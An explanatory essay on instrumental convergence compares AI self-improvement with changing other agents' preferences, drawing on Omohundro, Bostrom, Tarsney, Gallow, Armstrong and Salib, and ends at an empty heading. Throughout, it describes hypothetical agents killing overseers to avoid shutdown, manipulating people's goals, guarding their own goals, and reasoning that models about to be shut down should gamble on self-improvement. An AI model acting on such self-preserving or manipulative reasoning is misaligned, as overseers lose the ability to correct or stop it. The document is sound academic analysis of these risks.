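# Self-Improvement or Influence over Others' Preferences: Which Serves an Agent's Goals Better

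## Two ways for an agent to get more of what it wants

In decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is anything that has goals and chooses actions to achieve them. People are agents, and so, on most accounts, are firms, states and some computer programs. An agent can get more of what it wants in two broad ways. It can become better at getting it, or it can change what other agents want so that they help it or at least stop resisting. Writers on AI safety have studied both because a very capable AI system might do either, but they have mostly studied them separately, and few have asked which serves an agent better.

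A chess robot illustrates the choice. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, AI researcher Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It would win more with a better search algorithm, more computing power and chess tutors. It would also win more if nobody unplugged it, so Omohundro expects it to look for a way to permanently stop a roboticist who keeps trying to do so. A gentler option, which he does not mention, is for the robot to get the roboticist to care about its chess. The roboticist would then leave it plugged in and might even buy it a faster processor.

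Suppose the robot would win 100 games in the coming month if it ran throughout, but there is a 50% chance that the roboticist unplugs it before the first game. It can then expect 50 wins. With a better algorithm that would win 130 games in a full month, it can expect 65. If the roboticist instead comes to like chess, and the chance that he leaves the robot running rises to 90%, it can expect 90. Now suppose that chance was 95% to begin with, so the robot starts with 95 expected wins. The better algorithm raises that to 123.5, while changing the roboticist's preferences can raise it to 100 at most.

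### Goals, utility and convergence

Behind this arithmetic stands the standard model of rational choice. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture, counts as an intelligent system anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal and whatever the machinery inside. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over every possible outcome *o*, of the probability of that outcome given the action times its utility:

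EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · u(*o*)

An expected-utility maximizer takes the action with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. The chess robot's utility is its number of wins, so its expected utility at the start is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

Omohundro expects capable agents to end up behaving this way because others could exploit them if they did not. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without getting any closer to what they want. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it never meets a clever bookmaker or has a policy of not betting. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximization because the field does, but doubts that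 enough optimization must produce it.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. The chess robot's final goal is winning, and getting computing power is an instrumental goal because it helps the robot win. Capability is how well an agent achieves its goals across situations, whatever those goals are. Self-improvement is any step by which an agent raises its own capability, including building a more capable successor.

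Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we can infer little about what a system ultimately wants from its intelligence. Its instrumental goals may be easier to guess. He argues that some instrumental goals are *convergent*, meaning that achieving them makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many final goals and circumstances. Acquiring money is an everyday example for humans.

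Tarsney states this idea mathematically by assuming that nobody knows anything about an agent's final goals and representing that ignorance with a utility function drawn at random from a distribution. The distribution favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function, and gives probability zero to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. A goal is weakly convergent if such an agent, choosing between two situations, is always at least as likely to pick the one that ranks higher on that goal. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to pick the higher-ranked situation, and absolutely convergent if the agent always picks it with probability 1.

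Tarsney tests power as a goal, measuring it by the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one situation offers everything a second does and more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the first. If the first also widens the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Resources, information and gains in cognitive ability can all count as power on this measure.

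Real choices are seldom so simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal ranks every pair of options. Self-improvement and influence over others' preferences seem to be one of the pairs that can't be ranked this way. A robot with a better algorithm can beat opponents it could not beat before, while a robot with a friendly owner can keep playing in months when it would otherwise have been in a cupboard. Neither set of possibilities contains the other, so both routes may be worth having for almost any final goal, even though which one is better depends on the goal.

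### What the standard lists contain

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out a list of such goals for advanced AI systems of any design. He calls them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. On his account such systems will:

- model their own operation and improve themselves
- clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions
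- approximate rational economic behaviour
- protect their utility functions from modification, and the parts that measure utility from corruption
- protect themselves from harm
- acquire resources and use them efficiently

The list of drives varies between versions. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) names four, including creativity, while Omohundro's 2013 version groups all the drives under self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

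Bostrom's five categories are self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals unaltered), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and people file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons without feeling any urge to. He also allows for exceptions, including that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. This exception matters for comparing the two routes because it means other agents' help can substitute for an agent's own capability.

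Omohundro explicitly lists self-improvement, and Bostrom lists it as cognitive enhancement and better technology. Both also list protecting one's own goals. Neither separately lists changing other agents' goals, which is odd because both describe it from the side of the agent whose goals are changed. In his lecture, Omohundro worries about a book-loving agent that adopts the goal of burning books after a malicious arsonist suggests it. In 2013 he describes a system so poor that it accepts payment to modify its goals to promote a marketer's products. The arsonist and the marketer are also agents, and each gets more of what they want by changing another agent's goals. Agents have reason to guard their goals partly because others can gain from changing them.

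At least one later list includes influence over other agents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) lists survival, tools and resources, the preservation of existing goals, and "Convincing other agents to do what it wants", whether by manipulating them or by forming coalitions with them. That last item is broader than changing what others want, since coalition partners can keep their own goals. The paper leaves out self-improvement, but it presents its list as a set of examples, so an item's presence or absence does not settle how valuable it is.

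Perhaps influence over others' goals is missing from the older lists because it already falls under acquiring resources. Omohundro gives this reading some support when he writes in 2013 that, where others hold resources, systems will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder." A person who comes to share an agent's goal also brings resources to it, such as labour, money and knowledge.

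Influence over others' preferences still fits poorly under resource acquisition. The basic resources in Omohundro's lecture are space, time, free energy and matter, which have no plans and no reason to resist. Other agents have both, if the argument for goal preservation is right. The manipulation Omohundro mentions is a way to get what others have, and it can succeed without changing what they want. Some of the benefit of changing another agent's goals also has nothing to do with resources. When the roboticist no longer wants to pull the plug, the robot is safer but owns nothing new, so the benefit belongs under self-protection. Influence over preferences is better understood as a means to several items on the lists. Self-improvement is also a means to several of them, yet it got its own heading, so the difference probably reflects how Omohundro and Bostrom sorted their material more than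 any judgement about what each route is worth.

### Armstrong's box-pushing model

*Toy model*, a post by Stuart Armstrong on the forum LessWrong, includes both routes in one small model built to illustrate Omohundro's drives. The model grew out of an earlier puzzle with two agents, some boxes and a flagged square. Agent A wants exactly one box in the flagged square. Agent B earns a reward for every box it pushes there, and each box disappears on arrival to make room for the next. If B is rational enough and A is limited, B runs A over and then pushes in the boxes one by one.

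Showing that goals converge requires agents that want different things, so Armstrong adds three relatives of B:

- B− has exactly the opposite goal from B.
- BA has the same goal as A.
- BA# aims to keep agent A safe or, if there are several copies of A, as many of them as possible.

The larger board has two A agents, each carrying a remote control. The one marked B→∅ can turn off any B agent, and the one marked B→B′ can replace any B agent's utility function with that of any other. An agent that runs over an A takes its remote. The board also has two objects that agents can pick up. Winged shoes let their owner move much faster than the others, and a crystal ball lets its owner predict them. Armstrong suggests modelling the crystal ball by letting its owner move last, knowing what everyone else has chosen.

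Armstrong matches most of these objects to Omohundro's drives. The last column of the table, which is not his, matches them to the routes.

| Object | Drive, according to Armstrong | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal ball | Self-improve; be rational | Self-improvement |
| Winged shoes | Acquire resources | Self-improvement, in the broad sense of a gain in capability |
| B→B′ remote that works on any B agent | Perhaps acquire resources | Influence over others' preferences |
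| B→B′ remote that works only on the agent seeking it | Protect utility function; prevent counterfeit utility | Preservation of one's own goals |
| B→∅ remote that works on any B agent | Perhaps acquire resources | Neither: it removes a rival and leaves its goals alone |
| B→∅ remote that works only on the agent seeking it | Self-protection | Neither: it secures survival |

How an agent would use the B→B′ remote depends on whom it can target. An agent that can aim the remote only at itself wants to own it but never press the button. With a universal remote, B could turn B−, its direct opponent, into a second B that pushes boxes, which no pair of shoes could do. Armstrong's rules allow this move, though he does not spell it out.

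He first considers each agent as the only B on the board. B wants the A agents dead if it can get away with it. B− wants them dead if they can move boxes or build something that can. BA shares A's goal and would have no conflict with fully informed A agents, but it would kill them if it saw any chance that they would shut it down before it finished. Even BA#, the protector, would kill one A to stop it from taking a risk that endangered the other. The shoes and the crystal ball are worth fetching if they make any of this easier.

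Armstrong calls these results "only mildly supportive of convergent instrumental goals" and finds that everything depends on the particular situation. He says simple environments are good for illustration, but convergence is generally much stronger in richer ones. To show this, he puts one copy of each B agent on the same board and lets the A agents occasionally press random buttons. B, B− and BA now all want to kill the A agents and take the remotes, using any shoes or crystal balls they can find. They would want this even if each remote worked only on its new owner. BA# would kill a single A agent and use the captured remote to shut down the other B agents or change their goals.

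The richer case is stronger, but Armstrong argues it only in prose and computes no optimal strategies. He notes that several agents on one board would have to negotiate, which is hard to model. The remote also makes influence look easier than it is, because it works instantly, never fails and meets no resistance from its target.

### Worth, timing and actual behaviour

Armstrong never asks whether a B agent should go for the shoes or the remote. Answering that requires separating three questions that discussions of AI often treat as one: which route is worth more to the agent, which is available to it first, and which an actual system would take.

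How much each route helps depends on the agent's final goal and circumstances. In the two versions of the chess robot's month, the robot gained more from a friendly owner when it was threatened and more from a better algorithm when it was safe.

Which route an agent can take first depends on what it has access to. A robot may be able to talk to its owner from the day it is switched on while its own code stays locked, in which case the more valuable route may also be the later one. Omohundro doubts that such locks would hold, because a sufficiently intelligent system would treat them as another problem to solve, but this assumes the system is already good at solving problems. On Armstrong's board, the order is reversed for an agent that uses the shoes and the crystal ball to capture the remotes, because he put the remotes in the hands of agents that a B agent has to run over.

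An agent won't necessarily do everything that would help it reach its goals. In his statement of convergence, Bostrom goes in a single sentence from things that would increase an agent's chances to things that many agents are likely to pursue. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits that sentence into two claims, Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and argues that the second is much harder to establish. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent that cared about other people's freedom to make up their own minds might not pick up Armstrong's remote, however useful it was.

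Ngo, Chan and Mindermann suggest that a system trained on human feedback may learn the goal of being as convincing to humans as possible if its supervisors sometimes reward it based on false beliefs. Such a system would try to influence people because training had rewarded it for doing so, without having compared influence with self-improvement.

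## What an agent gains by becoming more capable

The algorithm that raised the chess robot's wins from 100 a month to 130 is only one way of becoming more capable. An agent can get better information, as when the robot learns which openings an opponent plays badly. It can choose better among the options it already has, as when a deeper search finds a winning move it would have missed. It can also gain new options, as when an arm lets the robot plug itself back in. Real upgrades usually combine these gains, but the argument for the value of each rests on different assumptions.

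### Information that costs nothing

Suppose an agent must choose between a certain utility of 0.6 and a gamble that yields a utility of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent takes the certain 0.6. Now suppose it can find out how the gamble will turn out before choosing, without losing any utility. Half the time it learns that the gamble will yield 1 and takes it, and otherwise it takes the 0.6. Its expected utility is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is 0.2 more than without the information.

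The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative for a single agent. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good worked within Leonard Savage's decision theory, whose agents maximize expected utility, and showed that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. The proof compares an agent that chooses an act *a* now with one that first sees the result *e* of an experiment:

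Choosing now: max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) · EU(*a* | *e*)

Choosing after the result: Σ P(*e*) · [max over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*)]

An agent that waits for a result before choosing can pick the best act for each possible result, while an agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all of them. Because the agent that waits can still pick the same act every time, waiting is at least as good, and it is strictly better if there is some chance that the result will lead to a better choice.

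Information that never changes a choice is worth nothing. In the example, a test that predicts the gamble correctly 80% of the time is worth 0.1, because a favourable result raises the gamble's expected utility to 0.8. A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a favourable result the gamble is no better than the sure option, which gives 0.6.

Ramsey proved before Good that acquiring free information benefits an agent in expectation. His proof is in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published long after his death. Torsell identifies a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner. Good's proof assumes that the agent learns something for certain and then adjusts its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents that learn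 from uncertain evidence.

Other assumptions are harder to relax. An observation is "free" only if it involves nothing the agent wants to avoid, including spending time or effort. Making the observation also must not change how likely the available acts are to succeed. The post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof assumes.

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent already picks the best act given its evidence, but a chess robot does not. It can see the whole board and knows the rules, so it gains by working out what follows from them. Tarsney accounts for such gains by counting cognitive improvements as a way of acquiring information, since they let an agent extract more from the evidence it already has. That seems reasonable, but thinking uses time and energy, so this kind of information is rarely free.

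### Bostrom's argument and his exceptions

Bostrom argues that improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He therefore expects many kinds of agents to want cognitive enhancement, and to value many kinds of information for the same reason.

Bostrom then gives many exceptions besides the agent with expert advisers. Intelligence takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to maintain, so an agent may prefer to have less of it. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. An agent may also have a final goal that involves not knowing something, like a reader who wants to be surprised by the end of a detective novel. Ignorance may also help an agent make commitments, send signals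 or satisfy other agents who care about what it knows. Bostrom thinks such social reasons often matter more to humans than simple cognitive gains.

He treats better technology in much the same way. An agent has to weigh its benefits against the resources and effort needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with what the agent already has. Whether it is an improvement depends on whose goals are at stake. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good instrumental reasons to do so.

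Bostrom expects cognitive enhancement to be enormously valuable in one case, when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence (an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's). Enhancement might then let it shape the future as it prefers. His general argument is weaker. He claims that enhancement tends to help, but because there are exceptions, it remains unclear how often the help is worth what the agent gives up for it.

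*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects to an earlier step in Bostrom's argument. It argues that his reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and it questions whether the existing accounts can support his more alarming conclusions. Another way to test the argument is to set up a decision, leave the agent's goals unspecified and calculate what it would choose.

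### Gallow's test with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what would be rational to pursue, because cognitive enhancement could help Sia but require giving up or risking too much.

In Gallow's model, a world is a complete way things might turn out, and Sia's desires give each world *W* a score *D*(*W*). Nobody knows the scores, so Gallow treats them as random. Every world has the same expected score, and its actual score is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that expectation. The scores are also independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't help predict how much she likes the others. She maximizes expected utility, with *D* as her utility function and *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) as the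 probability of world *W* if she does act *A*.

Gallow mostly considers what he calls "grand world" decisions, in which the worlds are so detailed that they include which act Sia chose. Two different acts therefore never lead to the same world, and Sia may care about how she reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, if she most wants to calculate the digits of pi, she might dislike taking any time off to do something else.

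Gallow proves that if Sia has only two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds whatever the options are, so in a one-off choice between an upgrade and no upgrade, she is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more options or can make further choices later, he finds three biases.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average of many random scores, so it tends to be middling. An act that leads to one world for certain keeps that world's score, however high or low, and is therefore more likely to come out on top (or at the bottom). If the scores follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

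‖*P*<sub>A</sub>‖ = √(Σ *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*)²)

This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for an even gamble between two worlds. The effect is modest. If Sia can choose between two acts with certain results and an even gamble between two other worlds, these assumptions imply that Sia will choose the gamble about 30% of the time and each certain act about 35% of the time. Gallow also proves that, in a grand world decision with *n* acts, Sia has at least a 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance of choosing any given act, which is 25% with three acts.

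Sia is also more likely to choose acts that give her more choices later. In one of Gallow's games, she is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day 80% of the time. In another, she can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, which gives her another choice if she survives. A Sia who sticks to the plan she made at the start is much more likely to play than to stop, so her tendency to favour later choices does not make her cautious.

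The remaining bias is towards keeping the agent's present desires. If new desires would make her choose *a* over *b*, adopting them in effect removes *b* from her options, and *b* may be what she wants now. Gallow finds a bias towards only this item on Bostrom's list, and it can count against self-improvement if becoming more capable risks changing her goals.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources, because none of these is straightforwardly connected to how much an act leaves to chance. He suggests that enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, because Sia can't know what she will choose once she is cleverer. Whether enhancement is worthwhile also depends on what she wants. If her only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve herself just delays the milk. Some people have told Gallow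 that self-improvement would have few downsides for a superintelligence, but he answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this assumes something about Sia's desires.

A reader who commented on Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of the paper, thought Gallow was comparing individual plans when he should have asked whether the best plan of all includes an improvement in the agent's technology. The reader described an agent that has a million steps to alter a world made up of a thousand numbers. At each step it can change a number by 0.01, or it can spend its first step improving its technology and change numbers by 0.1 from then on. Any one plan that includes the improvement is as likely to be worse as better than any one plan that doesn't. But if nine plans begin with an improvement and one does not, and each is equally likely to be the best, there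 is a 90% chance that the best plan begins with an improvement.

Gallow replied to a first version of this example by describing two opposing biases. There may be more plans that begin with an improvement, but their results may be less predictable, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The reader then removed both biases from the example by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

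The reader is right that the best plan is what matters. But if there are equally many plans for each first step, and Sia's scores for different worlds are independent and follow the same distribution, the best plan is no more likely to begin with an improvement than with any other step. The revised example therefore needs another assumption. The improvement helps if similar worlds tend to have similar scores, because changes of 0.1 then reach a more varied set of worlds than changes of 0.01, and the best of a more varied set is likely to be better. Most familiar goals work this way. For example, someone who wants a million dollars would probably also be happy with a million and one. Gallow's independence assumption rules out this link between similar worlds, and so excludes much of what makes capability useful.

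### Can options be ranked by power?

Tarsney does not assume independence, because he thinks ignorance of an agent's goals does not by itself justify it. His agent also cares only about final outcomes, not how it reaches them, so gaining an option it never uses leaves it no better or worse off. Sia, however, might mind having even an unused option.

Tarsney measures power by the range of things an agent can bring about. Under these assumptions, free information can widen that range but never narrow it. In the example with the sure 0.6, an uninformed agent has two plans, which are to take the sure payoff or to gamble. An informed agent has four, because it can also gamble only when the gamble will yield 1, or only when it will yield 0. (The last plan is foolish for anyone who wants the higher payoff, but an agent with other goals might like it.) Tarsney notes that this is closely related to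 Good's theorem. In his model, having better information is itself a way of having more options, and so is better reasoning if it works like information.

Agents may take risks to get such gains. Suppose that trying to find out how the gamble will end might leave the agent with 0. The agent should still try if the chance of that is below 25%, because at 25% trying is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the same as not trying. More generally, Tarsney shows that the agents he models will accept a small enough risk of something worse to reach a position that widens their range in every direction.

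Gallow could reply that real agents may dislike seeking power itself. Tarsney accepts that, with such an aversion, we couldn't be certain what an agent will do. But he adds that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so the agent might still be more likely than not to choose power. Both philosophers find that agents with random goals lean towards keeping more possibilities open, but they disagree about whether cognitive enhancement reliably does that.

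Even in Tarsney's model, knowing that power is useful often isn't enough to predict an agent's choice. In his proof that some options can't be ranked, he compares two options. If there are four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

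| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can say which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing which sort of agent is more common. The same problem can arise even between two forms of self-improvement, such as a better alarm system and a better search algorithm.

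Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. It is at least as good as any other position for every expected-utility maximizer, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence will predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining such power than about agents in a world where many others are powerful too. In that world, seeking power is risky and may require an agent to give up things it would like, such as a quiet private life.

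### When other agents can see the upgrade

Good's theorem and Tarsney's results assume that the agent's surroundings are fixed. The gamble, for example, pays 1 with probability one half whether or not the agent knows the result. But other agents may change their behavior when they see what an agent knows or can do, and then becoming more capable can leave that agent worse off.

The game of chicken shows how. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the first driver's payoff listed first:

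| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| First driver goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes, and in each, one driver goes straight while the other swerves. It also has a symmetric equilibrium in which both drivers randomize. If the other driver swerves with probability *q*, swerving has an expected payoff of 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*, and going straight has an expected payoff of 3*q*. These are equal when *q* is 1/2, so each driver swerves half the time and has an expected payoff of 1.5.

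*Strategic moves and commitment*, a chapter in an online text on behavioural economics, describes a driver who rips out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The other driver sees that the car will go straight and must choose between swerving and crashing. With the payoffs above, the other driver swerves for 1 rather than crash for 0, and the driver without a wheel gets 3. If that driver regained the option to swerve by getting a new wheel, and the pair went back to randomizing, the driver's expected payoff would fall from 3 to 1.5.

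Having more information can hurt an agent in the same way. If the first driver knows that the second can't see what he is doing, throwing out the wheel puts no pressure on the second driver, and both can still expect 1.5. A second driver who can see that the wheel is gone has to swerve and gets 1, which is 0.5 less. Better judgement can also hurt an agent. A driver whom everyone knows to be too reckless to swerve gets 3, and would lose that advantage by becoming sensible.

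Gallow describes a case in which an agent pays to stay ignorant. Sia wants only paperclips, and she chooses the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. People who have analysed her program have predicted, without error, whether she will later hand over one paperclip. If they predicted that she would, they have already given her 100. She can pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. If she learns it, she will see no point in handing over a paperclip, so they will have predicted that she wouldn't, and she ends up with 0. If she stays ignorant, she hands one over because doing so is a sign that she has received the 100, and she ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9.

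Both cases depend on other agents understanding the agent correctly. Bostrom notes that the usual proof that information has no negative value assumes "agents are not transparent to other agents." The predictors can read Sia's program, and the second driver can see the missing wheel. If the second driver didn't notice it and kept swerving half the time, the first driver would get 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 by going straight, no better than before. The second driver doesn't need to be certain, because with these payoffs swerving is better whenever the first car is more than 50% likely to go straight. Timing also matters, because two drivers who throw out their wheels at the same moment both get 0.

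The agents' goals must also conflict to some extent. Drivers who shared a goal would have no use for threats, and working steering wheels would mostly help them avoid each other.

An agent that can make binding commitments can avoid many of these losses. If Sia could bind herself to hand over the paperclip, she could skip the payment of 90, learn the prediction and still end up with 99. Likewise, a driver who can remove the steering wheel benefits from having one more option than a driver who can't. The harm comes from having an option that others know the agent can't give up, so an upgrade that lets the agent make reliable commitments may be worth having even among rivals.

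This matters more when more of an agent's success depends on such confrontations. Good's result applies with little change to a robot solving chess problems alone, as long as thinking takes little time and effort, and fairly well to an agent so powerful that other agents' reactions hardly affect it. An agent among rivals of similar strength has to consider how they will react to each improvement. Bostrom concedes that for superintelligences unsure whether they have such rivals, strategic considerations complicate the argument in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Even then, the loss in one confrontation has to be weighed against the gains elsewhere. For example, a driver who gets the steering wheel back may do worse at chicken but can steer the car the rest of the time.

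## Whether an improved agent would keep its goals

The chess robot would win 30 more games a month with a better search algorithm, but only if it still wanted to win at chess after installing it. If the upgrade made it want to win at checkers instead, it would be more capable but would win no chess games. Self-improvement and goal preservation both appear on the standard lists of instrumental goals, but they conflict when an agent can't become more capable without risking a change in its goals.

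The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that because of this conflict, most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. He takes the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI and applies them to an AI that is thinking of building one:

1. An agent that makes a more capable successor has no guarantee that the successor will share its goals.
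2. A more capable successor with other goals threatens the original.
3. An AI that could improve itself would be able to see this.
4. It would therefore refrain until it knew how to give a successor its own goals.

The successor may be a separate system or an altered version of the original. Salib sets aside whether the altered version is still the same agent, because the original's decision about whether to improve depends on whether anything will pursue its present goals afterwards.

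In his illustration, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect the world's steel. The new AI starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on. When the maker tries to disable it, the new AI destroys the maker, because it couldn't collect steel if it were disabled.

### Why a successor might want something else

The paperclip AI made an obvious mistake in giving its successor a different goal. A simple goal seems easy to pass on, but Salib thinks the AI would fail even if it trained its successor with its own objective function. An objective function is a formula that scores what a system does, and developers use one to train many AI systems.

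Part of the difficulty is which paperclips a system is rewarded for. If the formula rewards a system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor will want steel for its own paperclips, and the original will have built a better-equipped competitor. Salib expects most formulas to work this way, because a system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little. He grants that if both systems were rewarded for every paperclip in the world, their official goals would coincide.

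Even then, an agent and its successor might not want the same thing, because of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns in training to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. Salib compares this to evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who want food and sex, and who still want them after learning how evolution works. A paperclip AI that earned its rewards by bending metal might come to care about bending, while its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to care about that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original never cared about paperclips themselves and would consider the cast metal wasted.

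Salib cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI in a simulated world earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key helped it earn more rewards. In a new world with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. The experiment shows that misgeneralization happens, but not how often it would happen in a system that could design its own successor.

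Salib thinks capable systems would normally learn a goal other than the intended one. Many goals go along with the intended one during training, so a system will probably learn one of those first and build on it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around, since thinking about food is a better guide to what to do in the morning than thinking about one's number of descendants. And developers discard systems that visibly pursue the score directly by tampering with it. The original system can't avoid the problem by copying its own learned goals into the improved one, because they are spread across billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and it can't read them.

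This answer works well for systems that learn their goals from rewards, but less well for agents that keep their goals in an explicit utility function, as Omohundro expects advanced systems to do. Such an agent could copy the function and check the copy. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, suggests that today's kind of AI might eventually work out how to build a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. But the old system would have to find out what its own goals are before it could write them down for the new one, and Salib thinks it can't yet do that.

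### Upgrades that need no new mind

An agent could also try to become more capable without new training, by making exact copies of itself, running on faster hardware or learning more about the world. If such improvements are enough, it never has to risk creating a successor with different goals.

An exact copy starts with the same goals as the original, but Salib points out that those goals may refer to whoever holds them. If the original wants to maximize the metal it bends, the copy will want to maximize the metal the copy bends, and the two will compete for metal. (If the goal named the original, the copy would want the original to do the bending, and they would not compete.) Salib adds that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often behave in ways that diverge from their members' goals.

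Salib also posted a shorter version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, where several readers raised objections of this kind. One suggested that the AI could delete each copy after a short time or when it finished a task, and prevent copies from copying themselves. The reader admitted this carried some risk but thought an AI would probably accept the risk if it faced competitive pressure or feared being shut down. A copy with self-centred goals might object to being deleted, so the plan works best for agents whose goals aren't about the agents themselves.

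Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly safe improvement, but thinks it would be limited. Getting it might take many complicated actions in the physical world, perhaps including building a chip factory. People could notice these actions and stop them. Great speed might also change an agent's priorities. Following Bostrom, Salib imagines a computer emulation of a human brain that runs much faster than the original. The emulation would find it hard to deal with the slow world outside, and would have different reasons for choosing how to spend its time.

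Other readers thought he was underestimating the safe options. People already improve themselves with medication, meditation and deliberate practice, mostly without disaster. One reader said that if they were a mind running on silicon, they would happily switch to faster processors, then add a calculator or a search engine, and use the resulting intelligence to check whether deeper changes were safe. Another suggested better models of the world and narrow AI systems that serve as "fingers", and expected such steps to take an AI well above human level.

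Salib largely agreed, and suggested limiting "self-improvement" to changes that could plausibly alter an agent's goals in unplanned ways. He doubted that safer changes would bring equally large gains. But under this narrower definition, his conclusion is only that agents will avoid improvements that endanger their goals, which is much less surprising. Whether AI systems would stay near human level then depends on how much the safer changes can improve them, and neither side offered a way to estimate that.

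Another suggestion was that the agent make changes in small steps, keep backups and undo any step that went wrong. Salib replied that a system whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals, and would refuse to go back. That is a problem if the changed system controls the backups. If the original agent stays in control and tests each new version in isolation, it could delete any that failed, as long as it could recognize them.

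### How much risk is worth taking

Salib's argument holds only if the difference between the successor's goals and the original's would be bad enough, and is likely enough, to outweigh what the original would gain. He notes that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a system that fully shared its highest priorities, so its goals are at stake more than its survival.

Suppose the chess robot can expect 1,200 wins over the coming year without an upgrade. With the upgrade, it would win 1,560 games if it kept its love of chess and none if it didn't. The upgrade raises its expected wins if the chance of keeping the goal is above 1,200/1,560, or about 77%. If the upgrade would multiply its wins by ten, a chance above 10% is enough.

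The agent's prospects without the upgrade matter just as much. Suppose the robot's owner will replace it after a month unless it improves. It then risks only 100 wins by upgrading, so the original upgrade is worth installing if the chance of keeping the goal is above about 6%. Salib expects developers to stop running obsolete models, and mentions this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. It is also a reason for them to gamble on self-improvement, since models that will soon be shut down have little to lose if their goals change.

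### Which abilities arrive first

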